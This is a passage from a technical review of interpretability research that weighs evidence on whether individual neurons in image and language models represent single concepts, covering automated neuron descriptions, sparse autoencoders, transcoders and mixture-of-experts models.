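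Seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters showed both local and distributed coding. Early layers used sparse combinations of neurons for many features, while middle layers had neurons that seemed dedicated to broader properties of the context. The classifiers use labelled texts from the neuron's whole range of activations, which avoids the bias towards top activations. The results still depend on which texts serve as the contrast. A neuron that responds to both French and computer code will look like a pure French neuron if the dataset contains only French and English prose. Success with one neuron also doesn't rule out copies of it elsewhere in the network.

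Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal neurons in GPT2 language models*, compared five versions of GPT-2 that differed only in their random starting weights. They correlated the activations of neurons across the versions over 100 million tokens and found that 1–5% of neurons had close counterparts in the other versions. These neurons usually had a clear interpretation. If features had no tendency to line up with neurons, each training run would mix the features differently, and such matches would be very unlikely. The single neuron therefore seems to be a natural unit of description for this small minority.

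The other 95–99% of neurons may still represent recurring features, but in combinations that differ from run to run. A match does not prove that a neuron has only one meaning, since two networks could learn the same mixture. Two other papers give evidence for meaningful single neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* found that about 100 MLP neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour on a grammar task. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found that many features of a learned substitute for the MLP matched single neurons.

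Gerstner and Schütze recount that some of the recurring neurons found in the 2024 study are "suppression" neurons, which make a specific set of next tokens less likely. They seem to activate when a token from that set is plausible but not certain, so their top texts alone would suggest that they represent those tokens rather than suppress them.

### Describe, simulate, score

A large language model has too many neurons for people to read, so researchers have passed the job to other language models. Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI set the pattern in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023):

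1. Show GPT-4 several of a neuron's top-activating texts, with the activation at each token, and ask for a short description.
2. Give GPT-4 only the description and ask it to simulate the neuron, by predicting the activation at every token of other texts.
3. Score the description by the correlation between the simulated and the real activations.

"Language models can explain neurons in language models" used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, then scored each description by how well GPT-4 could simulate the neuron's activations from it. Just over 1,000 descriptions, about 0.3%, scored at least 0.8, and most scored far lower. Scores also fell as the model being described got larger. A low score may mean that the neuron responds to many things or to one thing that is hard to put into words, or that GPT-4 wrote a poor description or simulated a good one badly.

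A high score is also ambiguous, because the description may still miss one of the neuron's meanings. Suppose a neuron's real activations at five tokens are 0, 0, 10, 0 and 4, where the 10 and the 4 come from different meanings. A description that covers only the first meaning leads to simulated activations of 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0, which still correlate at 0.92 with the real ones. If the fifth activation were also 10, the correlation would fall to 0.61. The score depends mainly on how well the description predicts the strongest activations.

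Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested the same descriptions more strictly. They first treated each description as a claim that the neuron activates on all texts about a concept and on no others. Even the highest-scoring descriptions had high error rates. They then changed the neuron's activation, which had little or no effect on how the model handled the concept. The first test combines recall and precision, and its result resembles what Gale and colleagues found with the monarch butterfly unit.

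### Several descriptions per neuron

More recent methods allow a neuron to have several meanings. In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) collect 1,000 passages from the top 1% of a neuron's activations, sort them by content into five groups, and have a language model describe each group. To score a description, they have a language model write ten texts that fit it, and again use the AUC to compare the neuron's activations on these texts with its activations on 1,000 random ones.

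For GPT-2 XL, the best of a neuron's five descriptions scored 0.85 on average. The mean over all five was 0.65, almost the same as the 0.64 for the single descriptions by Bills and colleagues. For Llama 3.1 8B, the best scored 0.71 on average, and the mean over all five was 0.52, which is close to chance.

Comparing the best of five descriptions with a single description favors the new method. Each score is based on only ten texts, so it is noisy. If all five descriptions were unrelated to the neuron and their scores were independent, the best would still average about 0.61. The result for GPT-2 XL is well above this, which suggests that at least one group usually captures a real pattern in what excites the neuron. But the means show that the typical description is no better than before.

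The method also fixes the number of groups at five, even for a neuron with one meaning, and measures polysemanticity by how much the five descriptions differ. Kopf and colleagues report that a GPT-2 XL neuron, which earlier work had called possibly monosemantic, responds to diverse concepts, including quantities and indefinite articles. It is debatable whether those two are separate concepts, since "a year" and "two years" both express a quantity.

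PRISM selects passages by their average activation over 512 tokens, which favours neurons that respond to a topic throughout a passage over neurons that fire at one word. It also writes descriptions from positive activations only. This loses little for GPT-2 XL, which has ordinary neurons, but it ignores one of the two preferred stimuli of Llama's gated neurons. That may contribute to Llama's lower scores, although nobody has tested this. When Kopf and colleagues divided the activations into quarters, the descriptions worked about as well as usual for the top quarter and worse for the rest.

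*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) adds feedback to the description of neurons. A language model lists everything that a neuron's most strongly activating texts might have in common. The program splits this list into single conditions and groups similar ones, and each group becomes a candidate meaning. A language model then rewrites each meaning's description up to five times, based on how well earlier versions predicted the neuron's activations.

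| Model | Meanings per neuron | Score before rewriting | Score after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.5–5.5 | 0.33–0.46 | 0.39–0.52 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.2–2.5 | 0.45–0.60 | 0.55–0.66 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.3–2.4 | 0.46–0.49 | 0.56–0.59 |

The ranges cover four layers in each model. Rewriting raised the correlation by 0.05 to 0.10 in every case. The main comparison is with the same method without rewriting, so it provides little evidence about whether the grouping itself helps.

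The counts are harder to interpret because they depend on how many conditions the language model lists and how finely the program groups them. They therefore cannot be compared with the 3.6 patterns that Geva and colleagues found. The difference between Llama and the other two models is more informative because the procedure was the same, but the models differ in size, training data and much else. If anything, the counts underestimate how much a neuron responds to, because the method starts only from the strongest activations.

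*DUNE* (2026) shows that a neuron can have more than one meaning even if its description scores above 0.9. It splits neurons into narrower subunits and gives three examples from the small model Gemma 3 270M. The original descriptions of these neurons scored 0.64, 0.79 and 0.93. The neuron with the 0.93 description responded to both mathematical notation and everyday prose, and the method divided it into 24 subunits. Three neurons are too few to show how common this is.

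### Which activations the methods sample

The methods differ more in how they test a description than in where they get it.

| Method | Activations behind the description | Activations behind the test |
|---|---|---|
| Bills and colleagues | Top-activating texts | Top-activating and random texts |
| Kopf and colleagues | Top 1%, by average over a passage | New texts on the topic and random texts |
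| Liu and colleagues | Top-activating texts | Texts held back from the description |
| Gerstner and Schütze | Strongest texts for each sign combination | None, since people read the texts directly |

None of them draws its descriptions from the whole range. Testing a description on random texts as well as top examples is an improvement because it penalises a description that misses common weaker responses, but it does not show what those responses are. To find out, a researcher would also have to describe texts from the middle of the range, as *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* does with photographs. OpenAI's Transformer Debugger shows texts from several parts of a neuron's range, but Gerstner and Schütze note that it focuses on GPT-2 Small and does not handle gated neurons.

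Neurons can also be interpreted from their weights alone, which avoids having to choose texts. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) does this for neurons in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B by relating their weights to words. But weights can also be misleading. The weights of the "again" neuron in OLMo-7B suggested that its activation would usually be positive, but it was usually negative.

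Researchers can also describe units larger than neurons. In a mixture of experts, the feed-forward block is split into many experts, each with its own neurons, and only a few experts run for each token. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) generated automatic descriptions of whole experts in three such models. Most descriptions had an F1 score above 0.8, and those for Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs about 6% of its experts at a time, often exceeded 0.9. These scores do not show that any individual neuron has a single meaning, because an expert could have a clear specialty even if its neurons used a fully distributed code.

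## Comparing neurons with random directions and learned features

If single neurons are the natural parts of a network's code, they should be easier to interpret than other directions in activation space. A direction is a weighted combination of neurons, and researchers can study it as they would a neuron, by collecting the inputs that score highest along it. In image networks, neurons match human concepts much better than random directions do, but directions found by a learning algorithm often look even easier to interpret. In the later layers of language models, many of these learned directions lie close to single neurons.

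### Images along a random direction

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported that they could find no distinction between individual high-level units and random combinations of them. Let φ(x) be the list of activations that an image x produces in a layer. A unit's preferred image is the one for which a single entry of φ(x) is highest. For a random list of weights v, the researchers looked instead for the images with the highest weighted sum:

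φ(x)·v = v₁φ₁(x) + v₂φ₂(x) + … + vₙφₙ(x)

Vitalab's *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2021), a summary of the paper, explains that many of the images that score highest along a random direction are related in meaning. The summary adds that this casts doubt on the idea that networks separate the factors behind an image into individual units. On this view, the coherence of a unit's top images reflects a property of the whole layer rather than anything special about the unit.

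Random directions can have coherent top images even when the code is perfectly local, so the finding is weaker evidence against a local code than it seems. Suppose a layer has one unit for cats and one for cars. They are active equally often but never together, and their activations are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A direction with a weight of 0.8 on the cat unit and 0.6 on the car unit gives cat images scores of up to 0.8 and car images scores of up to 0.6. Every image that scores above 0.6 is therefore a cat, and the top images along this direction look just like the cat unit's top images.

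### Rotating the axes

Bau and colleagues tested the claim with *Network Dissection*, their method for matching units with concepts using labelled pixels. If interpretable directions are common, replacing the units with random axes should change which concepts have a match, but not how many. If training aligns concepts with units, fewer concepts should have a match after the replacement.

Bau et al. (2017) studied the 256 channels in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to classify scenes. They applied a random rotation Q to the layer's activations φ(x) and treated each entry of Qφ(x) as a unit. The number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%. When they applied the rotation gradually, the number fell as the axes turned further from the originals.

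*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* reports that rotating a layer's representation significantly reduced interpretability in both networks tested. The next layer can undo the rotation without changing the network's outputs, so lower accuracy cannot explain the loss of detectors. For most of the five concepts shown in the paper, the best single unit was a better match than the best direction after a rotation.

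The cats and cars example shows how both findings can be correct. Suppose the method marks the same number of positions as contain cats. The cat unit marks all the cats and nothing else, so its overlap score is 1. The mixed direction marks only 57% of the cats, and the rest of its marks fall on cars, so its score is only 0.4. Its strongest responses are still all to cats. A rotated axis in AlexNet mixes 256 units instead of two, so the overlap can fall much further.

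The tests also differ in what counts as a meaningful match. A viewer looking at a handful of top images can accept any theme they share, whereas Bau and colleagues required a match with a concept on a fixed list. Their test is stricter, but a direction with a clear theme would fail if that theme were missing from the list. The 80% figure also depends on their cut-off of 0.04, since a concept whose best score drops from 0.05 to 0.03 counts as lost.

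The rotation test is still the better evidence, because it fixes the standard in advance and covers a whole dataset. It shows that AlexNet's units are a privileged set of directions. But doing better than random directions is a weak requirement, since a unit can meet it while responding to several unrelated things.

### Separating the patterns in a neuron's top images

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, compared neurons with learned directions instead of random ones. They recruited 481 people for three online experiments with ResNet-50 and VGG16, two convolutional networks. For each of 80 neurons per network, they found a learned counterpart as follows:

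1. Take the 300 images that activate the neuron most, and record the activations of its whole layer for each.
2. Find ten patterns of activation that, added together in varying amounts, reproduce these records as closely as possible. Neither the patterns nor the amounts may be negative.
3. Choose the pattern that is most often the strongest among the 300 images.
4. Rank the neuron's strongly and weakly activating images by how much of this pattern they contain.

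Colin and colleagues gave participants the same task that Borowski and Zimmermann had used, choosing which of two new images goes with nine strongly activating ones. The first experiment also showed nine weakly activating images for contrast, so people could often succeed by elimination. In the other two experiments, the researchers chose contrast images with the same or related subjects where they could.

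| Experiment | Neurons | Learned patterns |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary contrast images | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet-50, contrast images with similar subjects | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16, contrast images with similar subjects | 77.1% | 81.5% |

All three differences were statistically significant. The advantage for ResNet-50 nearly doubled when elimination became harder, which suggests that the ordinary task understates that advantage. The learned patterns became easier to recognise in deeper layers, while neurons showed no reliable trend. The researchers checked that the patterns affected the networks' outputs at least as much as the matching neurons did.

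The method favors the learned patterns, though. It in effect sorts a neuron's own top images into ten groups and keeps the most common one, so the result should look more uniform than the full set. The experiment is good evidence that a neuron's preferred images often mix several patterns, but weaker evidence about the code of a whole layer. Colin and colleagues recommend repeating the comparison with patterns learned from full layers.

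They also measured how close each pattern d comes to a single neuron in a layer of p neurons:

H = (√p − ‖d‖₁/‖d‖₂) / (√p − 1)

Here ‖d‖₁ is the sum of the pattern's entries and ‖d‖₂ is its length. A pattern with only one neuron scores 1, and one spread evenly over the layer scores 0. The average score was 0.40 for ResNet-50 and 0.45 for VGG16. In a layer of 256 neurons, a pattern spread evenly over 100 of them would score 0.40, so by this measure the code is far from local. But ten patterns have to account for 300 varied images, and each pattern may combine several things that the network represents separately.

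### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder learns directions for a whole layer at once. It is a small network that rewrites each activation vector x as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, describe the standard design, in which each feature has an encoder vector eᵢ, which detects it, and a decoder vector dᵢ, which adds it to the reconstruction:

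fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ·x + bᵢ)

x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_F d_F

Training adjusts the vectors and the constants bᵢ and c to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises activity, so the autoencoder learns to use few features for each input. A larger λ gives a sparser description and usually a less accurate one.

In the toy model with three features in two dimensions, the features point in directions 120 degrees apart, so neither hidden unit represents a single feature. An autoencoder with three entries can use those directions as both encoder and decoder vectors, so that each entry represents one feature. For the input (1, 0), the three weighted sums are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, the rectifier leaves 1, 0 and 0, and the decoder restores (1, 0).

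Researchers interpret a learned feature much as they interpret a neuron, starting with the texts that produce the highest values of fᵢ. They can also examine its decoder vector to see what the feature contributes.

Templeton and colleagues trained three such dictionaries, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model that Anthropic released in 2024. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and many features responded to the same concept in several languages and in images, although the autoencoders had been trained only on text. To test whether features were specific, the researchers picked some that were easy to interpret and had Claude 3 Opus rate the texts that activated each one on a scale from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match).

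These dictionaries describe the residual stream, which has no neurons and in principle no privileged axes. We would learn little about neurons from finding that learned directions there are clearer than the stream's individual entries. A fair test of a neuron code has to use an MLP's activations or the function it computes.

A transcoder is better suited to that purpose. It has the same two-layer design, but it takes the MLP's input and predicts the MLP's output. Researchers can therefore compare a feature's encoder vector with a neuron's input weights, and the feature's decoder vector with the neuron's output weights.

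### Ratings of learned features and neurons

*Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), by Trenton Bricken and others at Anthropic, compared neurons with dictionary features in a one-layer transformer. Colin and colleagues recount that one of its authors rated 162 neurons and features and found the features substantially more interpretable. The rater saw examples from across each unit's activation range, which is a better test than using only the examples that activate it most. However, the result rests on one person's judgement of a very small model.

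Automated scoring has since produced the same ranking in larger models. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* reports that learned features score higher than neurons on the standard tests, and that transcoder features score higher than sparse autoencoder features. There are several reasons not to conclude that learned features are the network's true units.

The number of learned features depends on the size of the dictionary. When a dictionary grows, a broad feature often splits into narrower ones, and the sparsity penalty encourages this. If "red" and "triangle" have directions at right angles, and an image activates both with strength 1, two separate features incur a penalty of 2λ, but a single "red triangle" feature pointing halfway between them incurs only about 1.41λ. An autoencoder with spare entries can therefore reduce its penalty by learning the combination, even if the network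 handles colour and shape separately. Templeton and colleagues found that the dictionary size needed to get a feature for a concept is related to how often the concept occurs.

High scores can also reflect the text instead of what the network has learned. Heap and colleagues reported in 2025 that features learned from transformers with random weights can get good automated scores. This can happen because an untrained transformer still passes on information about which token it has received, and a dictionary can learn features for particular words from that. A good description of what excites a feature is therefore not enough to show that the model uses it, though features from trained models may still be meaningful.

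The reconstruction is also incomplete. The dictionaries of Templeton and colleagues explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. If 35% is missing, the leftover vector is typically about 59% (the square root of 0.35) as long as the activation's deviation from its average. The dictionary has no clean feature for whatever the network represents in that leftover part. In the largest dictionary, which nominally has 34 million features, about 65% of the features never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens, compared with 2% in the smallest. The nominal count therefore overstates how many things the dictionary describes.

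### Learned features that match single neurons

Two lines of work cast doubt on the idea that neurons are a poor starting point. In one, some researchers built compact circuits from raw neurons. In the other, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues kept only the stronger neuron activations and treated them as if they came from a sparse autoencoder (*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, 2025). *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* recounts that these thresholded neurons matched learned dictionaries on standard benchmarks.

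Stepan Shabalin and Mateusz Piotrowski, who wrote that last paper, then asked what transcoders add to the neurons. Their models have gated neurons, each with one preferred stimulus for positive activations and another for negative ones. The first lies roughly along the sum of the neuron's gate and input weights, and the second along the gate weights minus the input weights. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore count each neuron as two units, one for each sign.

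They call a transcoder feature a "neuron feature" if its encoder and decoder vectors both have a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with those of the same neuron. In Gemma 3 4B, which has vectors of 2,560 numbers, a random direction would have a similarity below 0.1 even with the closest of the layer's 20,480 signed neurons, so such matches are not accidental. These matches can still be inexact, since at a similarity of 0.7 about half of the vector's squared length lies outside the neuron's direction.

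Shabalin and Piotrowski examined 13 published transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. Two thirds of the way through the models, neuron features made up 4.5% to 39% of the dictionary but produced 38% to 83% of all feature activations, and more than half in most cases. On average, they were over ten times as active as other features. They were much rarer in early layers. Their share of the dictionary also varies with model size.

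Neuron features produced only 13% to 25% of activations in five transcoders that the researchers themselves trained on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, compared with about 65% in two published transcoders for the same model. The training methods differ, and the researchers acknowledge that the share depends on the method and the cut-off. The figure of "over half of late-layer activations" therefore depends on the transcoders used as well as on the language models.

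### The top of the range and the rest of it

To compare how coherent neurons and features are, Shabalin and Piotrowski gave Claude Haiku 4.5 ten excerpts that activate one unit and ten that activate another. They then asked it which group another excerpt belonged to. When all the examples came from the top of each unit's activation range, neurons scored about as well as transcoder features. When the examples came from ten bands covering the full range, scores fell noticeably more for neurons than for features.

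This pattern would be expected if many learned features are neurons with a higher threshold. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, a typical neuron feature is active only about a third as often as its neuron, and the neuron's activation accurately predicts whether the feature is active (median AUC of at least 0.977). The two are like the earlier first-layer units with biases of 0 and −0.9, which have the same preferred stimulus but differ greatly in selectivity. The feature's advantage over the full range may therefore come partly from excluding the neuron's weaker and more varied responses.

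The judge in this task only has to tell two units apart, and a neuron that responds to both recipes and tax law is easy to distinguish from one that responds to football. High scores therefore do not prove that each neuron has a single meaning.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also found a case where recombining neurons helped. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 were active, but each also responded to other things. The transcoder had features that combined two to four neurons and responded only to red. This is only one prompt, but it is what a distributed code should look like, because the combination has a clearer meaning than any of its neurons.

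### Word pairs

A larger test used 1,500 common word pairs, such as "social security" and "prime factors". For each pair, Shabalin and Piotrowski collected 1,600 texts that contained it and 1,600 that contained only one of its words. They searched the first six layers for the neuron and the transcoder feature that each best separated the two groups. They then found the text in a large collection that most activated each, and checked whether it contained the pair.

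| Model | Neurons whose top text contains the pair | Learned features whose top text contains the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.0% | 75.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.6% | 21.7% |

The Qwen figure comes from a transcoder trained to reconstruct the output from smaller parts of its dictionary as well as from the whole. An ordinary transcoder reached only 2.6%. Transcoders can therefore learn clean features for word pairs, but whether they do depends heavily on the training method.

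The neurons still carried a great deal of information about the pairs. In Gemma, classifiers using a single neuron had an average AUC of 0.85 to 0.89, depending on the layer, and those using eight neurons reached 0.98 to 0.99. A neuron that responds strongly to texts about government benefits and moderately to "social security" could help to identify the pair even if the pair is not its preferred stimulus. Examining only preferred stimuli misses this information because it lies in responses below each neuron's maximum and is spread over several neurons.

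Neurons did better on broader concepts. In 113 classification tasks on topics such as sentiment, programming languages and toxicity, the best single neuron had a higher average AUC than the best single transcoder feature in all nine comparisons, by 0.03 to 0.07. Learned features therefore do not always make a concept easier to read from one unit, although, given the word-pair result, we cannot conclude that the neurons represent these concepts cleanly.

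### Features that disappear when training is repeated

If a dictionary reveals the network's own features, training it again from a different random start should produce roughly the same ones. Paulo and Belrose found that sparse autoencoders differing only in their starting weights learn mostly different features. Shabalin and Piotrowski repeated this test with pairs of transcoders on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B and counted the features that had a close match in the other run.

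| Dictionary size | Features found in both runs | Neuron features among them | Others among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 | 2,200 |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 9,600 | 3,400 |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,100 | 5,400 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 | 7,800 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 | 11,500 |

The researchers emphasise that even a dictionary of a million features contains only about 22,000 stable ones, close to the layer's 20,480 signed neurons, and that most stable features are neuron features in every dictionary except the largest. This is strong evidence that neurons are not arbitrary axes. But the last column shows that other stable features became about five times as numerous, and they outnumber the neuron features in the largest dictionary. The paper's summary, that only neuron features correspond stably to something in the MLP, is therefore too strong.

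Shabalin and Piotrowski also compared how transcoders and MLPs respond to small changes in their input. They used the Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which each output number changes with each input number. At layer 22, the transcoder's Jacobian had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the MLP's. Neuron features alone reached the same figure, while all the other features together reached only about 0.05. This suggests that the other features often imitate the MLP's output without reproducing its computation. The comparison somewhat favours neuron features, because the MLP's Jacobian is itself a sum of contributions from individual neurons, which these features resemble by definition.

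In another test, the researchers kept only the strongest neuron activations at each token and added a trained linear correction to the MLP's output. This kept the model's predictions closer to the original's than transcoders did, but reconstructed the MLP's output less accurately. Some of what transcoders reconstruct may therefore have little effect on the model's predictions. However, the comparison is uneven because the researchers trained the correction partly to preserve those predictions and gave the transcoders no similar help.

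The choice of starting weights matters even more than these comparisons suggest. When Shabalin and Piotrowski initialised a transcoder's encoder vectors near the directions of neurons, 92% of its features still had a similarity above 0.5 with a neuron at the end of training, compared with 11% after a random start. The neuron-initialised transcoder also reached the same loss faster. A dictionary of mostly neuron-like features and one of mostly other features can therefore reach about the same training loss on the same layer, so that loss alone cannot establish whether the layer's code is local or distributed.

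## Comparing models of different size and sparsity

In the toy models of superposition, features shared neurons when there were too few neurons for each feature to have its own. A larger network could give more features their own neurons, but it may also learn more features. Comparing models could show which effect is stronger, but "scale" can mean more parameters, more training data, or more neurons with fewer running at once, and most comparisons change several of these together. For image models, researchers found no overall benefit from more parameters or more data. For language models, the most promising results come from networks that run only a few of their neurons at a time, though well-controlled tests are rare.

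### Nine image models

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) compared nine networks, from GoogLeNet with 6.8 million parameters to ConvNeXt-B with 89 million. They drew 84 units at random from each. They used Borowski and colleagues' task, in which people study a unit's preferred images and then choose which of two new photographs activates it more. At least 63 people per model completed 40 main trials each, so about 30 people judged each unit.

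When the preferred images were photographs, people chose correctly about 80% of the time for every model, and most differences between models were not statistically significant. ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, the newest designs, scored lower than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old. The networks' accuracy on ImageNet ranged from about 60% to 85%, but the more accurate networks did not have more predictable units.

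These comparisons only partly isolate the effect of size, because GoogLeNet and ConvNeXt-B differ in design as well as in number of parameters. ResNet-50 and WideResNet-50 are a closer pair, since the second is mainly a wider version of the first, and the researchers found no practically relevant difference between them either.

Zimmermann and colleagues tested the effect of data by comparing a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer trained on about a million ImageNet photographs with CLIP versions trained on 400 million images. The architectures are similar, but the training task also changed, because CLIP learns to match pictures with text. More data did not raise the average score. In the CLIP models, however, units in later layers were clearly easier to predict than units in early ones. The researchers suggest that large datasets may help the later layers but harm the early ones, which an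 average over all layers would hide.

The 80% score also applies only to images at the extremes of each unit's activation range. For two of the networks, the researchers replaced the most extreme new photographs with slightly less extreme ones, from around the 99th percentile of activation. Accuracy dropped sharply when the preferred images were photographs, and fell nearly to chance when they were synthesised. The researchers also checked whether units that are active for fewer images are easier to predict, as one might expect if sparse units stood for single things, and found no meaningful relation.

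### An automatic score for 70 million units

Human experiments are too expensive to cover whole networks. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, therefore replaced the participants with DreamSim, a model trained to judge how similar two images look to people. For a new photograph q, the program computes the average similarity to the unit's strongly activating images, minus the average similarity to its weakly activating ones. If this difference is Δ(q⁺) for the photograph that really activates the unit more and Δ(q⁻) for the other, the estimated probability of a correct choice is

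p = 1 / (1 + exp(−α[Δ(q⁺) − Δ(q⁻)]))

The constant α adjusts the program's confidence to match human scores. For example, q⁺ might have a similarity of 0.6 to the strongly activating images and 0.3 to the weakly activating ones, while q⁻ has similarities of 0.35 and 0.4. The differences are then 0.3 and −0.05, and with α = 6 the probability p is about 0.89. A unit's score is the average of p over 20 such choices.

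The score correlated at 0.80 with human results for individual units, close to the researchers' estimated maximum of 0.82 given the noise in the human data. They also used the score to predict which units in two networks would be easiest and hardest, and tests with 236 new participants confirmed the prediction.

Zimmermann and colleagues then scored more than 70 million units in 835 image models. More accurate models tended to have less predictable units. The models differ in architecture and training data, so this correlation does not show what causes the decline. But the researchers saw the same relation while networks were training. That comparison is better controlled because it follows a single architecture over time, but it concerns accuracy rather than size. The score also has the same limits as the human task.

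### Neuron features in larger Gemma models

An early result in language models pointed the same way, when Bills and colleagues found in 2023 that automatic descriptions of neurons scored lower in larger models. A 2026 result in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* seems to point the opposite way. The paper counts how many features of a transcoder, a sparse learned substitute for an MLP, closely match a single neuron. Two thirds of the way through the Gemma 3 models, these features made up 5.9% of the dictionary at 1 billion parameters and 37.1% at 27 billion.

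The paper attributes the rise with model size to the growing number of neurons, since all four dictionaries had about 262,000 entries. The table shows the number of neurons as a share of the dictionary's size, counting each neuron twice, once for each sign of its activation.

| Gemma 3 model | Neurons per layer | Signed neurons, relative to dictionary size | Neuron features in one late layer | Neuron features, average over the later half |
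|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 6,912 | 5.3% | 5.9% | 3.6% |
| 4B | 10,240 | 7.8% | 8.9% | 7.2% |
| 12B | 15,360 | 11.7% | 15.6% | 10.7% |
| 27B | 21,504 | 16.4% | 37.1% | 17.7% |

The number of neurons tripled, which explains much of the rise but not the jump to 37.1%. That figure includes many duplicates. It corresponds to about 97,000 features in a layer with only 43,000 signed neurons, so at least 54,000 features must match a signed neuron that another feature already matches. The average over the later half of the layers, which uses a stricter cut-off for a match, follows the number of neurons more closely.

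Another measure is the share of all feature activations that neuron features produce. In the single late layer, it rises from 58% in the smallest model to 83% in the largest. Averaged over the later half of the layers, it shows no steady trend (48%, 53%, 43% and 55%). In the Qwen 3 models, the share of neuron features grew 2.6 times from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, again with a dictionary of fixed size. The number of neurons per layer grew 2.8 times, so these models likewise show little beyond the growth in neurons. The Gemma trend is therefore weak evidence that neurons become clearer with size, especially since a match with a learned feature does not prove that a neuron has only one meaning.

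The same paper's classification tasks compare model sizes more directly. For Qwen 3, the average AUC of the best single neuron rose from 0.837 at 1.7 billion parameters to 0.876 at 8 billion. The average AUC with 16 neurons rose almost as much, from 0.886 to 0.921. The pattern is similar for Gemma 3 between 1 and 4 billion parameters. In the larger models, these concepts seem easier to read from small groups of neurons but not much more concentrated in single ones.

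### Why sparse routing might help

In a dense model, every neuron in a layer processes every token. In a mixture of experts, a small network called the router selects a few experts to run for each token. The model can therefore have many more neurons in total without using more computation per token, and the extra neurons can represent rare features.

Routing also limits which inputs reach a neuron. Suppose a neuron's weights would make it respond to "bank" in texts about both money and rivers. If the router sends the river texts to another expert, the neuron will respond to the word only in texts about money. This makes its activity easier to interpret, even though its weights are no more specific.

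Sparser routing may reduce superposition for another reason. In toy models, Elhage and colleagues found that features that rarely occur together are the most likely to share neurons. A router that sorts text by topic would send many of these features to different experts. The features left within one expert would occur together more often, so sharing neurons would cause more interference. *The Expert Strikes Back* cites toy experiments by Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) in which sparser routing reduced superposition. But a router may also sort tokens in ways that don't separate these features, so the effect in large models has to be measured.

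### Single neurons in experts and dense layers

*The Expert Strikes Back* tested 12 language models on 58 concepts, including parts of speech and elements of computer code. For each concept, the researchers collected 5,000 tokens, half of which contained the concept. They then trained classifiers on 1 to 64 neurons from an expert or a dense MLP, and reported the F1 score for the best layer and, in a mixture of experts, for the best expert.

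Experts did better than dense layers, and the gap was largest with a single neuron. In the mixture-of-experts models, one neuron often did nearly as well as a larger group. Most comparisons matched the models by active parameters, the number used for each token, so the mixture-of-experts models had more parameters in total. But OLMoE-1B-7B, which uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token, also outperformed the dense OLMo-7B, which uses all 7 billion. Total size is therefore not enough to explain the difference, though these two models were developed separately rather than trained for this comparison.

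Models that run a smaller share of their experts also scored higher. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs about 6% of its experts, scored higher than Mixtral-8x7B, which runs 25%. These models also differ in many other ways, including their training data and the number and size of their experts.

The testing method could also favour experts. A layer with 100 experts provides 100 scores to choose from and a dense layer only one, so the best expert may lead partly by chance. The researchers also tested each expert only on the tokens routed to it. This is reasonable, because its neurons do nothing for other tokens, but it can upset the balance between tokens with and without the concept. If 95% of the tokens that reach an expert have the concept, a classifier that labels every token as having it gets an F1 score of 0.97, compared with 0.67 on a balanced sample. A high score may then reflect the routing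 instead of a neuron's selectivity. A fairer test would rebalance the tokens after routing and divide the dense layer into as many groups as there are experts.

### Word pairs in Gemma 4

Mixture-of-experts neurons also did better when Shabalin and Piotrowski ran their word-pair test on Gemma 4 26B A4B. Each layer of this model has 128 routed experts with 704 neurons each, and eight of these experts run per token. A shared expert with 2,112 neurons always runs. Each layer therefore has about 92,000 neurons, of which about 7,700 run for each token, whereas each layer of Gemma 3 4B has 10,240 neurons and runs them all.

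The top text of the best routed neuron contained the pair for 20.1% of the pairs, compared with less than 1% in the dense models Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B. The paper concludes that this is far beyond what any dense model could achieve, but it tested only these two dense models, both much smaller in total size. The difference could come from the sparse routing, the larger number of neurons or other changes between model generations.

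Comparing Gemma 4's routed neurons with its other neurons, apparently those of the shared expert, removes some of these alternatives, because both groups belong to the same network and learned from the same data. Only 0.9% of the top texts for the other neurons contained the pair. However, there are about 43 times as many routed neurons, so the search had many more chances to find one for a rare pair.

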